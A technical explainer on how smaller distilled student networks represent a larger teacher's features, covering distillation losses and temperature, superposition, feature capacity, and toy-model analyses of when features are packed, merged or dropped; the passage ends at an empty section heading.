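# How smaller distilled networks represent a larger teacher's features

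## Features, superposition and the choices open to a smaller student

Knowledge distillation trains a small neural network, the student, to reproduce the outputs of a large, already trained network, the teacher, on a set of inputs called the transfer data. The student needs much less compute to run than the teacher. *Distilling the Knowledge in a Neural Network* (Hinton, Vinyals and Dean, 2015) named the method and set its standard form, building on earlier compression work by Rich Caruana and collaborators.

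Training a student to match its teacher's outputs does not determine how the student represents the input internally. A trained network's hidden layers represent properties of the input, called features, such as whether a passage is in French or contains computer code. A large teacher may have many more features than a small student has room for. When two of the teacher's features would take up the same room, the student can pack them, keeping both separately readable in overlapping directions; merge them, keeping only some combination such as their sum; or drop one. Packing and merging can be hard to tell apart because they can give the same value on a standard measure of how much room a feature has.

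### What the student learns from

When a teacher network classifies a photograph of a BMW, its last layer produces a raw score, or logit, for every possible class, and the softmax function turns these scores into probabilities. Nearly all the probability goes to the right answer, but Hinton and colleagues saw value in the small probabilities given to the wrong ones. The chance of mistaking the BMW for a garbage truck is tiny, yet many times larger than the chance of mistaking it for a carrot. That ratio carries information about how the teacher generalises that is missing from the label "BMW" alone.

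Probabilities that small hardly register in a training loss. Hinton and colleagues therefore divided every logit by a temperature T before applying the softmax:

P_i = exp(z_i / T) / Σ_j exp(z_j / T)

Here z_i is the teacher's logit for class i and P_i is the resulting probability. Suppose the logits for BMW, garbage truck and carrot are 10, 4 and 0. At T = 1, the ordinary softmax, the probabilities are about 99.75%, 0.25% and 0.005%. At T = 4 they are about 77%, 17% and 6%, so an error on the garbage truck now adds noticeably to the student's loss. During training, the student computes its probabilities, Q_i, from its own logits at the same temperature. After training, it runs at T = 1.

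The usual distillation loss is the Kullback–Leibler divergence between the two distributions:

KL(P ‖ Q) = Σ_i P_i log(P_i / Q_i)

It is zero when the student matches the teacher exactly and positive otherwise. A language model puts out a distribution over the next token (a word or part of one) at every position in a text, so the loss becomes an average over the L positions, in the form that appears in *Scaling Laws for Task-Specific LLM Distillation* (2026):

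loss = (1/L) Σ_k KL(P_k ‖ Q_k)

Hinton and colleagues wrote their distillation loss as a cross-entropy, which differs from this one only by a term that does not depend on the student. When they combined it with an ordinary loss on the correct labels, they multiplied it by T² because the gradients from softened targets shrink as 1/T².

The divergence weights each term by the teacher's probability. At T = 1, outputs to which the teacher gives almost no probability therefore add almost nothing to the loss, and a feature that affects only those outputs barely helps the student reduce that loss. A different temperature changes these weights, but Luong and Chen (2026) observe in *Rethinking the Role of Temperature in Large Language Model Distillation* that most work on distilling language models leaves it at 1. They distilled a GPT-2 model with 1.5 billion parameters into one with 0.1 billion.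 Tuning the temperature raised the student's average ROUGE-L score, which measures overlap with a reference answer, from 19.70 to 25.53 across three instruction-following benchmarks. With the reverse divergence, KL(Q ‖ P), which weights each term by the student's own probability, tuning raised the score only from 23.21 to 23.70.

The best distillation temperature can depend on the student's size. On handwritten digits, Hinton and colleagues found that all temperatures above 8 worked about equally well for students with 300 or more units in each hidden layer. With 30 units per layer, temperatures between 2.5 and 4 worked significantly better than higher or lower ones. High temperatures push the student to match even the teacher's most negative logits, and the researchers suggested that a student much too small to capture everything can gain by ignoring those logits.

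None of these formulas includes a hidden layer, so in the basic method the student can use any set of internal features that reproduces the teacher's outputs. Some variants also match the teacher's internal activations. *Folding Language Models into Themselves* (2026) lists DistilBERT, which matches hidden states, and TinyBERT, which also matches attention maps.

### Features as directions

A feature here is a property of the input that a network represents as a direction in its activations. Much of the vocabulary comes from *Toy Models of Superposition* (2022), in which Elhage, Hume and colleagues trained very small networks on synthetic data. They concede that "feature" is hard to define satisfactorily, but they roughly mean a property to which a sufficiently large network would devote a separate neuron.

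If feature i has the value x_i and the direction w_i, the activations of a layer are

h = x_1 w_1 + x_2 w_2 + … + x_N w_N

and a feature absent from the input contributes nothing, because its value is zero. This is an approximation. Shi, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Feature Superposition in Neural Networks*, a survey of the field, cite quantities that vary along curved surfaces in activation space and concepts that spread over several dimensions.

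The vector h has m components, where m is the layer's width. The number of features, N, can be far larger. Liu, Liu and Gore (2025), in *Superposition Yields Robust Neural Scaling*, point out that a language model must represent more than fifty thousand tokens, as well as abstract concepts, in a space of at most a few thousand dimensions. At most m directions can be mutually perpendicular in m dimensions, so a layer that represents more than m features has to give some of them overlapping directions, which is called superposition.

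The price is interference. Reading feature i by projecting the activations onto its direction gives

w_i·h = |w_i|² x_i + Σ_{j≠i} (w_i·w_j) x_j

where the first term is the signal and the sum is what leaks in from every other feature. A term in that sum vanishes when the two directions are perpendicular. It also vanishes whenever the other feature happens to be zero on that input, and this second way out is what makes superposition workable.

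A feature's activation probability, p, is how often it is nonzero, and a sparse feature has a small p. Its importance is how much the training loss rises per unit of squared error in the feature. In the synthetic set-up of Elhage and colleagues, the loss is Σ_i I_i (x_i − x′_i)², where x′_i is the value read back, and the experimenter sets each importance I_i by hand. A feature can be both sparse and important. For example, a feature for the name of an obscure drug might be active once in a million tokens but determine the next word when it is. Liu and colleagues combine the two properties in their toy model, where features are ranked by frequency alone. In distillation, a feature's importance depends on how far an error in it moves the student's output probabilities away from the teacher's, and nobody sets it by hand.

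### Neurons that respond to several things

Interpretability researchers often find polysemantic neurons, which respond to several unrelated things. Such neurons are not necessarily a sign that a network has too many features for its neurons.

A layer of two neurons can hold two features along the directions (1, 0) and (0, 1), so that each neuron responds to one feature. Rotating both directions by 45 degrees turns them into (1, 1)/√2 and (−1, 1)/√2, and both neurons then respond to both features. But the directions are still perpendicular, so the features don't interfere, and rotating back restores the original arrangement. For this reason Shi and colleagues define superposition in terms of directions rather than neurons. Features are in superposition if their directions overlap and a single decoder, meaning any rule for reading feature values out of the activations, can still recover each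 one to a chosen accuracy.

Shi and colleagues also cite Lecomte and colleagues, who found that random initialisation can make neurons polysemantic even in layers wide enough to give every feature its own dimension. Having more polysemantic neurons than its teacher therefore does not by itself show that a student is too narrow to do this.

### How much of a dimension a feature has

Scherlis, Sachan and colleagues (2022), in *Polysemanticity and Capacity in Neural Networks*, put a number on the room a feature occupies. Its capacity is

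C_i = |w_i|⁴ / Σ_j (w_i·w_j)²

with the sum running over all features, i included. A feature with a direction of length 1 that is perpendicular to all the others has only its own term in the denominator, so its capacity is 1/1 = 1. It has a whole dimension to itself. Two features that share one axis in opposite directions, +1 and −1, each have capacity 1/(1 + 1) = 1/2. For an absent feature the direction has length zero and the formula reads 0/0; Scherlis and colleagues set the capacity to 0, the limit it approaches from almost every direction.

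Fractions other than a half also occur. Three directions in a plane at 120 degrees to one another have dot products of −1/2, which gives each feature 1/(1 + 1/4 + 1/4) = 2/3 of a dimension. The three capacities add up to 2, the width of the plane. In general the total cannot exceed m, so the limit for a student half as wide as its teacher is half the teacher's limit.

### Two features in one dimension

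The smallest case that shows all three outcomes has two features and a width of 1, so h is a single number. The reading for each feature is h multiplied by that feature's weight, with any negative result replaced by zero by the ReLU, a common activation function. Three sets of weights give the following readings, where a feature is 1 when on and 0 when off.

| Weights | Outcome | Read back from (1, 0) | Read back from (0, 1) | Read back from (1, 1) |
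|---|---|---|---|---|
| [1, −1] | Packing | (1, 0) | (0, 1) | (0, 0) |
| [1, 1]/√2 | Merging | (½, ½) | (½, ½) | (1, 1) |
| [1, 0] | Dropping | (1, 0) | (0, 0) | (1, 0) |

With the packed weights, h is the difference between the two features, and its sign shows which one is on. When both are on, they cancel, and h is the same as if neither were on. With the merged weights, h is proportional to the sum of the features, so the student can recover their total but not which one was present. With [1, 0], the student always recovers the first feature perfectly and never recovers the second.

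Each of these failures occurs because different inputs produce the same h, so no decoder can tell them apart. Packing gives the same h when both features are present as when neither is. Merging gives the same h when only the first is present as when only the second is. Dropping gives the same h for any two inputs that differ only in the second feature. Which of these errors does the least harm depends on how often the features occur, how much they matter and whether they tend to occur together.

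Capacity identifies the dropped feature, which has capacity 0, but it does not distinguish the packed features from the merged ones. The packed features have capacity 1/2 each. For each feature in the merged pair, |w_i|⁴ is 1/4 and the denominator is 1/4 + 1/4, so the capacity is also 1/2. The two codes differ only in the sign of the overlap, which is lost when the overlap is squared. Scherlis and colleagues note that a set of capacities does not determine the weights. An experiment that measures only what fraction of a dimension each feature has would therefore not show whether a student can still tell the features apart.

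### Readable by what?

The packed pair above comes back correctly only because the decoder includes a ReLU. Shi and colleagues work through the same case with two independent on/off features, each with activation probability p. The ReLU decoder errs only when both are on, which happens with probability p². Each feature has variance p(1 − p), so the share of that variance which the decoder recovers is

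R² = 1 − p² / (p(1 − p)) = 1 − p/(1 − p)

At p = 0.1 this is 89%, and at p = 0.01 it is 99%. A purely linear decoder does much worse on sparse features. Half the variance of h comes from each feature, so the best linear prediction of either explains exactly half of its variance, however rare the features become. (When p is above one third, the simple ReLU reading is actually the worse of the two.)

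Linear probes, which are linear classifiers trained on activations, are a standard tool for checking what a network represents. A probe can score low on a feature that a nonlinear decoder could recover almost perfectly, so a low score alone does not show that a student has dropped the feature. The network's own later layers can apply similar nonlinearities, and Elhage and colleagues gave this as their reason for including a ReLU in the toy model.

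The gap persists when up to k features can be active at once. Shi and colleagues report that reading them all with one fixed linear map requires a width that grows nearly as k². A width of order k log(N/k) is enough for a decoder that solves an optimisation problem for each input, given suitable directions.

In a real network, nobody knows the feature directions beforehand. Researchers estimate them with a sparse autoencoder, a second network that learns to approximate each activation as a sum of a few directions from a large dictionary. The autoencoder can split one feature into several. Sarkar and Deka (2026), in *Geometric Limits of Knowledge Distillation*, used 32,768 directions for a layer of width 1,024. They trained theirs to minimise ‖h − ĥ‖² + λ Σ_j |z_j|, where the first term is the squared error between the activation h and its reconstruction ĥ, and the second is a penalty on the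 dictionary coefficients z_j.

### Short of width, layers or parameters

A student can be narrower than its teacher, shallower, or both, and capacity as defined above concerns only width. In *Inverse Depth Scaling From Most Layers Being Similar*, Liu, Kangaslahti and colleagues (2026) describe width as limiting what a network can represent, and depth as limiting how well it can transform what it represents. They tested depth alone with a toy teacher of 128 layers and students of 6 to 48 layers, all 32 dimensions wide. Because the widths were equal, the students had as much room for features as the teacher, so the remaining error came from the missing layers. They also fitted the losses of about 200 language models with separate terms for width, depth and data. The width and depth terms were each roughly inversely proportional to width and depth, with exponents of 0.98 and 1.2 respectively,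 though the depth exponent is much less certain.

Many distilled language models have fewer layers than their teacher but the same width. The students in *Revisiting Intermediate-Layer Matching in Knowledge Distillation* (2025) have three, six or nine layers to the teacher's twelve, and they keep its width because they start as copies of its layers. A lack of dimensions therefore can't explain anything they lose. Sarkar and Deka varied width instead of depth. Their students keep all 24 layers of the teacher, the language model Pythia-410M, and range in width from 128 to 1,024.

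Even that design does not isolate width completely. A Transformer's parameter count grows roughly as depth times width squared, so the narrowest of these students has 18 million parameters and the widest 405 million. A narrow student that does badly may therefore lack either room for features or the parameters to compute them. If the parameter count is held fixed instead, a wider model must be shallower. *The Model Shape Behind Scaling Laws* (2026) focuses on this trade-off.

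*On the Complexity of Neural Computation in Superposition* (Adler and Shavit, 2024) analyzes that second shortage by comparing the network size needed to store features with the size needed to compute new ones, such as whether two given features are both on. If only a few of N features are on at once, a number of neurons proportional to log N can be enough to store them. Computing N new features takes at least on the order of √(N log N) neurons and N log N parameters. For a million features, ignoring constants and using base-2 logarithms, that is about 20 neurons for storage and about 4,500 for computation.

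Adler and Shavit present the bound as a limit on how far distillation can shrink a model without loss. Shi and colleagues are more cautious. The bound applies to an architecture that must be able to compute any function in a large family, depending on its parameters, and a single function from that family may have a much smaller implementation. A student imitates only one teacher, so applying the limit to it would first require showing that imitating that teacher meets the theorem's assumptions.

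## What toy models say about which features are kept, shared or dropped

A network with fewer dimensions than features has to make errors, and training pushes it towards those that add least to the loss. Very small networks trained on synthetic data show clearly how much loss each kind of error adds, because the experimenter knows every feature and sets its frequency and importance. For two features in one dimension, a short calculation gives these losses exactly.

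### The model and its two competing terms

Elhage and colleagues wanted to know whether a network can pass a long list of feature values through a narrow layer and still read them back. The input x is a list of N feature values. Each value is zero with probability 1 − p and otherwise uniform between 0 and 1, independently of the rest. The network computes

h = Wx

x′ = ReLU(Wᵀh + b)

The matrix W has m rows and N columns, and column i is the direction w_i of feature i. The same weights write the features into h and read them out. A bias b_i shifts each reading before the ReLU. Training adjusts W and b to minimise the average of Σ_i I_i (x_i − x′_i)². If a feature has no direction (w_i = 0), the model can only output a constant for it. The best constant is the feature's average value, which the bias supplies.

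Without the ReLU, the loss has a simple form, which Elhage and colleagues adapted from a result of Saxe and colleagues on linear networks:

loss ~ Σ_i I_i (1 − |w_i|²)² + Σ_{i≠j} I_j (w_i·w_j)²

The first sum is the loss from features that the network represents weakly or not at all. It falls to zero when every direction has length 1, and Elhage and colleagues call this reduction in loss the feature benefit. The second sum is interference, which is zero only if all the directions are perpendicular. Take two features of importance 1 and a width of 1. The weights [1, −1] represent both features and give a first sum of 0 and a second of 2, while the weights [1, 0] drop one feature and give a first sum of 1 and a second of 0. Dropping a feature therefore gives the lower loss. A linear network of any size never gains by representing more than m features.

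The ReLU changes the second sum. Suppose that exactly one feature is on, with the value 1. Adding up the loss over which feature that is gives

Σ_i I_i (1 − ReLU(|w_i|² + b_i))² + Σ_{i≠j} I_j ReLU(w_i·w_j + b_j)²

If w_i and w_j point more than 90 degrees apart, their dot product is negative. When only feature i is active, it makes the reading for feature j negative, and the ReLU turns that into zero, which is correct because feature j is off. Negative interference therefore causes no error on inputs with one active feature. With the weights [1, −1], both sums are now zero.

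Positive interference is still harmful. A negative bias can remove it when it is small, but the bias also lowers the output for a feature that is active, so w_i has to be longer to compensate.

When two or more features are active, negative interference increases the loss again because it lowers readings that should be positive. How much this matters depends on how often such inputs occur. With 20 features and p = 0.01, about 16.5% of inputs have exactly one active feature and only 1.7% have more, so the loss on single-feature inputs largely determines how the features are arranged. This reasoning applies only when the expected number of active features, Np, is small, which may not be the case in a large network.

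### Twenty features in five dimensions

Elhage and colleagues trained this model with N = 20, m = 5 and importances I_i = 0.7^i, so an error in the most important feature counts almost 900 times as much as one in the least important. With every feature always on (p = 1), the network represented the five most important features along perpendicular directions and dropped the other fifteen, as a linear network does at every p.

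As p fell, the ReLU network represented more than five features. Less important features were the first to share dimensions, in pairs pointing in opposite directions, while the most important features each kept their own dimension. At the lowest values of p, all the features overlapped with others, some of the interference was positive, and the biases turned negative. A larger version with 80 features in 20 dimensions gave similar results.

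A toy model with five features and two dimensions represented more of the features as they became sparser. When the features were dense, the two most important each had their own axis and the other three were absent. At p = 0.2, where p is the probability that a feature is active, the four most important formed two opposite pairs and the fifth was still absent. At p = 0.1, all five were present, arranged as a pentagon.

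Researchers at Redwood Research, DeepMind and OpenAI each replicated some of these results before publication. More recently, Bal (2026), in *From Geometric Recovery to Causal Validation*, trained the model with 32 features in 8 dimensions, p = 0.05 and importances of 0.9^i. The model represented 22 features well and shrank the directions of the 10 least important almost to zero, instead of representing all 32 a little less well.

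The borders between the outcomes are sharp. Elhage and colleagues returned to two features and a width of 1 to isolate one of these borders. They varied the second feature's importance from a tenth to ten times the first's, and p from 1 down to 0.01, training ten networks at each setting. The settings fell into regions where the second feature was absent, shared the dimension, or had it to itself. Each arrangement of the weights has its own loss curve, and where two curves cross, the best arrangement changes and the weights jump. The lowest loss is continuous at the crossing, but its slope changes abruptly.

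When the best arrangement of features changes abruptly, training does not always switch to the new one. Elhage and colleagues found that gradient descent has trouble moving from one arrangement to another, so they often had to train several networks and take the best. A network can therefore keep an arrangement that was better earlier in training, or one that its random starting point made more likely.

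### Two features competing for one dimension

Suppose the first feature has importance 1 and activation probability p_1, and the second has importance r and activation probability p_2. As before, the features are independent, and their values are uniform between 0 and 1 when they are active.

If the network drops the second feature, its best constant output is the mean, p_2/2, and the average squared error is the feature's variance. The mean square is p_2/3 and the square of the mean is p_2²/4, so

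cost of dropping = r (p_2/3 − p_2²/4)

The first feature comes back perfectly and adds nothing.

With the packed weights [1, −1] and no bias, the network makes an error only when both features are on, which happens with probability p_1 p_2. The hidden value is then x_1 − x_2. If x_1 is the larger, the reading for the first feature is x_1 − x_2, which is too low by x_2, and the reading for the second is 0, which is also too low by x_2. Both errors are thus equal to the smaller of the two values. The average square of the smaller of two uniform values is 1/6, so

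cost of packing = (1 + r) p_1 p_2 / 6

For two equally important features that are each on a tenth of the time, dropping costs 0.031 and packing 0.0033.

When the features are equally frequent, p_1 = p_2 = p, packing is cheaper if

p < 2r / (1 + 2.5r)

When the second feature is much rarer than the first, the p_2² term becomes negligible. Both costs are then proportional to p_2, which cancels, leaving

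p_1 < 2r / (1 + r)

| Importance of the second feature (r) | Equal frequency: packing wins if p is below | Second feature very rare: packing wins if p_1 is below |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.57 | 1 |
| 0.5 | 0.44 | 0.67 |
| 0.1 | 0.16 | 0.18 |
| 0.01 | 0.020 | 0.020 |

Surprisingly, the right-hand column shows that the second feature's rarity doesn't affect whether dropping it lowers the loss. That depends instead on how often the first feature is on. Representing a rare feature reduces the loss only slightly, but it also causes little interference, because the two features interfere only when both are on. If p_1 is 0.05, the network gets a lower loss by packing the second feature, even if that feature is almost 40 times less important than the first and is on only once in a billion inputs.

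The thresholds depend on how the feature values are distributed. Shi and colleagues analyze the equal case with features that are either on or off, and find that packing is better than dropping a feature when p < 1/2, if the network outputs 0 for the dropped feature. If it outputs the mean instead, the threshold falls to 1/3. Packing does better with uniform values because two features that are on together usually cancel only partly.

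The comparison also covers only a few candidate weights, and others can have a lower loss. In a comment published with the work of Elhage and colleagues, Tom McGrath of DeepMind solved the two-feature model exactly for a network without biases. When both features were frequent and important, the best weights were close to [1, 1]/√2, which merges the features even though they are independent. For two equally important features without biases, the loss is p/3 for dropping, p/3 − p²/4 for merging and p²/3 for packing, so merging has the lowest loss of the three when p is above 4/7, or about 0.57. If biases are added, dropping and merging have the same loss.

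McGrath also found that the best weights can change gradually with p, so part of the border is less sharp in the trained networks. The table is therefore more reliable on when packing helps than on what replaces it.

### When a feature's own rarity counts against it

Another experiment by Elhage and colleagues seems to contradict the right-hand column of that table. They trained networks with five equally important features in two dimensions. With p = 0.05 for all five, the directions formed a regular pentagon. As they made one feature rarer and kept the others at p = 0.05, the pentagon first stretched, with the other four directions moving closer to the rare one. When the rare feature was about 2.5 times rarer than the others, at p of roughly 0.02, the other four formed two opposite pairs and the rare feature had no direction.

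The difference comes from positive interference. Two features in one dimension can point in opposite directions, so neither raises the reading of the other. In a pentagon, each direction is 72 degrees from its two neighbours, and the cosine of 72 degrees is 0.31. If one neighbour is on with value x, the reading for the rare feature is 0.31x when it should be zero. This error occurs whenever a neighbour is on, even if the rare feature is never on.

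A rough estimate shows how the balance shifts. Take a regular pentagon with directions of length 1 and no biases, and consider only inputs with one active feature. The two neighbours, each on 5% of the time, add an average squared error of

2 × 0.05 × 0.31² / 3 ≈ 0.003

to the rare feature's reading. Being able to read the feature saves about q/3, where q is its own activation probability. At q = 0.05 the saving is 0.017, more than five times the error. At q = 0.01 the two are about equal. The actual change comes earlier, at about 0.02, partly because the fifth feature also harms the other four. To make room for it they have to leave their opposite pairs, and then they interfere positively with one another. That cost does not shrink with q either. (Biases and the stretched shape lower all these figures in the trained networks, so the estimate explains the direction of the effect better than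 its size.)

Whether rarity counts against a feature thus depends on how crowded the layer is. In m dimensions, at most 2m directions can avoid positive overlap with one another, and m opposite pairs reach that limit. Two features in one dimension are within the limit, while five features in two dimensions exceed it. A language model has many times more features than dimensions, so it is far beyond the limit.

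### Many features active at once

The small cases rely on inputs with only one or two active features. Guo, Liu and Gore (2026), in *Emergent phases of superposition*, studied the same model with 10,000 features, of which an average of 50 were active at a time. All the features were equally important and equally frequent, yet in the narrower networks some had vectors of substantial length and the rest had vectors of almost zero length. As the layer widened, the number of represented features grew until it included all of them. This number exceeded the layer's width, m, at every width tested, so the represented features had to share dimensions even in networks that left others out.

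With so many features active, interference behaves like random noise. In their approximation, the noise on any one reading has a variance of about

(number of active represented features) × (mean square of an active value) / m

when there are many more represented features than dimensions. With 50 active features, whose values are uniform between 0 and 2 in this study, and a width of 265, the noise has a standard deviation of 0.5, half the average value of an active feature. Nothing in the formula refers to the frequency of the feature being read. Each feature is off on 99.5% of inputs, and on every one of those inputs the network has to keep the noise out of its reading.

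Comparing the two costs gives the width at which everything fits. Leaving a feature out costs an amount proportional to p, whatever the width. Including it costs an amount that rises roughly as p² and falls as 1/m. They balance at a critical width of order

A ln(N/A)

where A is the average number of active features. For 50 active features out of 10,000 this is about 265, up to a constant factor. Below the critical width, widening the layer reduces the loss only slowly. Above it, the loss falls roughly as 1/m.

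Guo and colleagues also made the frequencies unequal, with p falling as a power of a feature's rank. More frequent features were then more likely to have a direction, and as the layer widened, the network added features roughly from most to least frequent. A more uneven distribution raised the critical width but lowered the loss, because the features still missing seldom occurred. Rare features come last in this crowded setting, as they do in the pentagon. They also come last in the ideal case without superposition, where, according to Liu and colleagues, the network represents the m most frequent features perfectly and the rest not at all.

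### Dividing up a fixed number of dimensions

Scherlis and colleagues offer a more general account. They treat the capacities C_i as shares of a budget of m dimensions. They assume the network has found the best weights for each possible set of shares, which leaves only the shares to choose.

If more capacity never makes the loss worse, the best network uses the whole budget. Let g_i be the marginal value of capacity for feature i, meaning how fast the loss falls as C_i grows. At the minimum there is a single threshold t such that

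- g_i = t for every feature with a share between 0 and 1;
- g_i ≥ t for every feature with a full dimension;
- g_i ≤ t for every feature with none.

Features that share dimensions have equal g_i when the loss is at its minimum, because otherwise moving a little capacity from a feature with lower g_i to one with higher g_i would lower the loss. A feature's capacity stops at 1 because it cannot use more than a whole dimension, even if its g_i is still above the threshold. Its capacity stays at 0 if even the first small amount would lower the loss less than the same amount given to another feature.

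If each additional unit of capacity given to a feature helps less than the last, it makes sense to spread capacity over several features, which then share dimensions. If each unit helps more than the last, it is best to represent one feature fully before starting another, so every feature ends up with a full dimension or none.

To find out which case applies, Scherlis and colleagues solved a model in which the network has to compute y = Σ_i v_i x_i², where v_i is the importance of feature i. It has only m units, each of which squares a weighted sum of the features. The features are independent, with mean 0 and variance 1. The expected loss is

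(k − 1) Σ_i (|w_i|² − v_i)² + 2 Σ_{i≠j} (w_i·w_j)²

which again weighs the benefit of representing features against interference. The new quantity is k, the average of x_i⁴, known as the kurtosis. It measures how heavy-tailed a feature is, that is, how much of its variance comes from rare large values, and for a bell-shaped (Gaussian) distribution it is 3. Overlapping directions put unwanted products x_i x_j into the output. Such products are large only if two features are large on the same input, which is unusual when each feature is nearly always close to zero. A higher kurtosis therefore makes the first sum count for more, while the weight on interference stays at 2.

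The solution turns on whether k is above 3. If it is not, the m most important features get a dimension each and the rest get nothing. If it is, a band of sharing opens up. Features with v_i above t get a full dimension, features with v_i below 2t/(k − 1) get none, and those in between get

C_i = ((k − 1) v_i / t − 2) / (k − 3)

Sparse features are heavy-tailed, so their kurtosis, k, is high. If a feature is on with probability p and is uniform around zero when on, then k = 9/(5p), and sharing becomes possible once p is below 0.6. At p = 0.05, k is 36, and the most important feature in the band where features are shared can be 17.5 times as important as the least important.

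One example at that value of k has six features in three dimensions. Five of the features have importance 1 and the sixth has importance V. When V is 1, each feature gets half a dimension. The sixth gets a full dimension once V reaches 2.3, which leaves 0.4 of a dimension for each of the others. The sixth is dropped when V falls to 0.09.

These details affect the numbers but not the general rule. All the features in this model have the same distribution, so it cannot make one feature rarer than the others. When Scherlis and colleagues ran the ReLU model of Elhage and colleagues, capacities tended to stay near 1/2, the value for opposite pairs, instead of changing steadily as in their own model. With six features in three dimensions, a feature in the ReLU model could keep sharing even when it was orders of magnitude more important than any other. The limit of 2m directions may explain this.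 Three opposite pairs hold six features with no positive interference, but giving one feature its own dimension would leave five features in two dimensions, where the limit is four.

### What this predicts for a student

Applying these results to distillation means treating the teacher's features as the list x that enters the student's narrow layer. To do this, Sarkar and Deka assume that the teacher's features are sparse, that the student allocates its dimensions to features by importance, and that the student's hidden layer is the main bottleneck.

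On those assumptions, a narrower student should keep a large set of the teacher's features, usually many more than it has dimensions, and drop the others altogether rather than represent them all slightly worse. It should first drop features that contribute little to the distillation loss, either because errors in them hardly change the output probabilities or because they seldom occur. A small change in width or in the data could completely remove a feature that was only just kept. Features that tend to occur together are an exception, because a very narrow network may keep only their combination. In *From Data Statistics to Feature Geometry* (2026), a ReLU network with 12 correlated inputs did this below a width of 6 and switched to arranging the features in opposite pairs above it.

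For rare features, the prediction depends on crowding. A student with at most twice as many features as dimensions could represent a rare feature in the direction opposite a more common one with almost no added error. A student of a language model is unlikely to have enough dimensions for this. Sarkar and Deka counted about 220 active features per token in the middle of Pythia-410M, which is much closer to the setting of Guo and colleagues than to one or two active features at a time. In that setting, the student is expected to drop rare features first.

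The relevant frequency p is how often a feature occurs in the transfer data. Suppose the teacher learned a feature for some programming language, but the transfer data contain no code in that language. The feature's p is then zero, so dropping it adds nothing to the loss. If a crowded student kept it, its reading would still pick up noise from the other features. Dropping it therefore gives a lower loss, however useful it was to the teacher.

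These results apply to a student that has reached the lowest loss its width allows, but rare features take a long time to learn. Bal trained networks with 20 features and 20 dimensions, enough for each feature to have its own. At p = 0.01, about 82% of the features still appeared to be sharing dimensions after 1,500 training steps, but none were after 8,000. A student whose training stops early may therefore represent its rare features badly even if it is wide enough to represent them well.

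The weakest part of the argument is the assumption that the teacher's features act as the student's inputs. Elhage and colleagues describe x, the toy model's input, as the activations of an imagined larger network that has a neuron for every feature and no interference. A real teacher has more features than neurons, so its features interfere with each other, and the student imitates some of that interference. The student also has to compute its own features from text, because the teacher supplies only output probabilities and not feature values.

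The loss is different too. For small errors, the Kullback–Leibler divergence is approximately quadratic in the logit errors, which partly justifies the toy model's squared error. But when two features affect the same outputs, their errors can cancel or reinforce each other, whereas the toy model penalizes each error separately. A student could therefore lack one of the teacher's features and still match the teacher's outputs in some other way. It could also fail to learn a feature it had plenty of room for, because training never produced a way to compute it.

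## When a narrow network merges features

The losses calculated so far for packing, merging and dropping features assume that features occur independently, but in real data they often don't. Photographs that contain fur usually also contain ears and eyes, and a court report that mentions a plaintiff usually mentions a defendant. When two features nearly always occur together, a direction for their sum can give a lower loss than a direction for either one alone, and a network short of dimensions may keep only the sum.

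### Features that occur together

Elhage and colleagues added correlation to their toy model by linking features in sets. On any input, the features in a set were either all zero or all active, with independent values when active. With two linked pairs in two dimensions, training gave the members of each pair perpendicular directions. With two sets of ten features in ten dimensions, the directions within each set were nearly perpendicular. The overlaps therefore fell between features of different sets, where they do less harm. An overlap within a set would distort the readings of active features whenever the set was active. When only one set is active, its overlaps with the other set affect only readings that should be zero, and the ReLU can remove that interference if it is negative.

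Three pairs of linked features have less room in two dimensions, so training placed the members of each pair side by side. If two linked features overlap positively, each raises the other's reading only on inputs where that reading should be positive anyway. A negative overlap would lower the reading on those same inputs. Features that never occurred together pointed in opposite directions, so the ReLU could remove the interference.

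With still less room to spare, a pair collapses. Both features, a and b, get the same direction, and the layer holds only (a + b)/√2. This is the pair's first principal component, the single combination that captures most of the pair's variation. The other component, (a − b)/√2, disappears. Elhage and colleagues trained networks with three linked pairs in two dimensions at different activation probabilities, and found roughly these ranges:

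| Activation probability p | Collapsed pairs |
|---|---|
| Up to 0.05 | None (the six directions form a hexagon) |
| 0.05 to 0.15 | One |
| 0.15 to 0.2 | Two |
| 0.25 to 0.5 | All three |

Above 0.5, the solution came closest to that of a linear network. More frequent features collapsed more because different pairs were then active on the same input more often and interfered with one another. Giving up the differences within pairs leaves only three directions to place, and three directions can sit 120 degrees apart, where every overlap is negative. (Some networks collapsed a pair even though a better arrangement existed, which Elhage and colleagues put down to a failure of optimisation.)

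A short calculation shows how much of a linked pair the sum retains. Let a and b be active together, with independent values uniform between 0 and 1. The average of a² is 1/3 and the average of ab is 1/4, so

average of ((a + b)/√2)² = 1/3 + 1/4 = 7/12

average of ((a − b)/√2)² = 1/3 − 1/4 = 1/12

Together these make 2/3, the average of a² + b². The sum a + b keeps 7/8 of the pair's average squared magnitude, while keeping one feature and discarding the other keeps only 1/2.

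The features need not be perfectly linked for merging to pay. Suppose each is active with probability p and, whenever one is active, the other is active with probability c. For two equally important features in one dimension, without biases, the average losses are

merging: p (1/3 − c/4)

packing in opposite directions: p c/3

dropping one: p/3

All three are proportional to p, so the comparison depends only on c. Merging has a lower loss than packing when c is above 4/7, or about 0.57. Independent features have c = p, which recovers the earlier threshold for features without biases and explains why rare independent features are better packed. But two features that each occur once in a million inputs would still merge if they nearly always occurred together.

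The network loses the difference between a and b. If a is 0.9 and b is 0.1, the merged direction gives a reading of 0.5 for each, exactly as if both had been 0.5. If only the defendant appears in a court report, the student represents the defendant and the plaintiff as each half present. Such inputs are uncommon when c is high, so these errors add little to the average loss, even though the lost difference could completely change the right answer on a particular input.

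### Overlap that helps

Correlated features can also share dimensions without becoming indistinguishable. *From Data Statistics to Feature Geometry* attributes the collapse in Elhage and colleagues' experiment to its simple correlations. Each pair varied independently of the others, so every principal component carried a substantial share of the variance, and the network could not discard any of them without losing much information. In text, correlations extend over large groups of words, and a few components capture much of the variance.

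The study trained a ReLU network to reconstruct which of 10,000 common words appeared in a passage of Wikipedia text. The directions representing the months formed a circle in roughly calendar order, because neighbouring months tend to appear in the same passages. None of these directions were perpendicular, yet a linear decoder recovered 98% of the months' variance. The overlap helped because each active word provided evidence about the others.

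The results for "Beatles" and the band members' surnames are closer to merging. In real passages, the network recovered more than half of each word's variance, but it recovered almost none when the researchers switched on one of the words alone. Related words in the passage supplied most of the signal, and a negative bias with the ReLU suppressed false positives in similar passages where the word was missing. A student with such features would do well on typical text but badly on an input that contained a feature without the others that usually occur with it.

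Narrow layers encourage this arrangement. At width 200, the word directions clustered clearly by meaning. The clusters weakened at width 800 but came back when the researchers added weight decay, a penalty on large weights. Giving each of N features its own direction of length 1 requires a total squared length of N, while projecting the data onto its m main components requires only m.

### Copying or averaging the teacher's neurons

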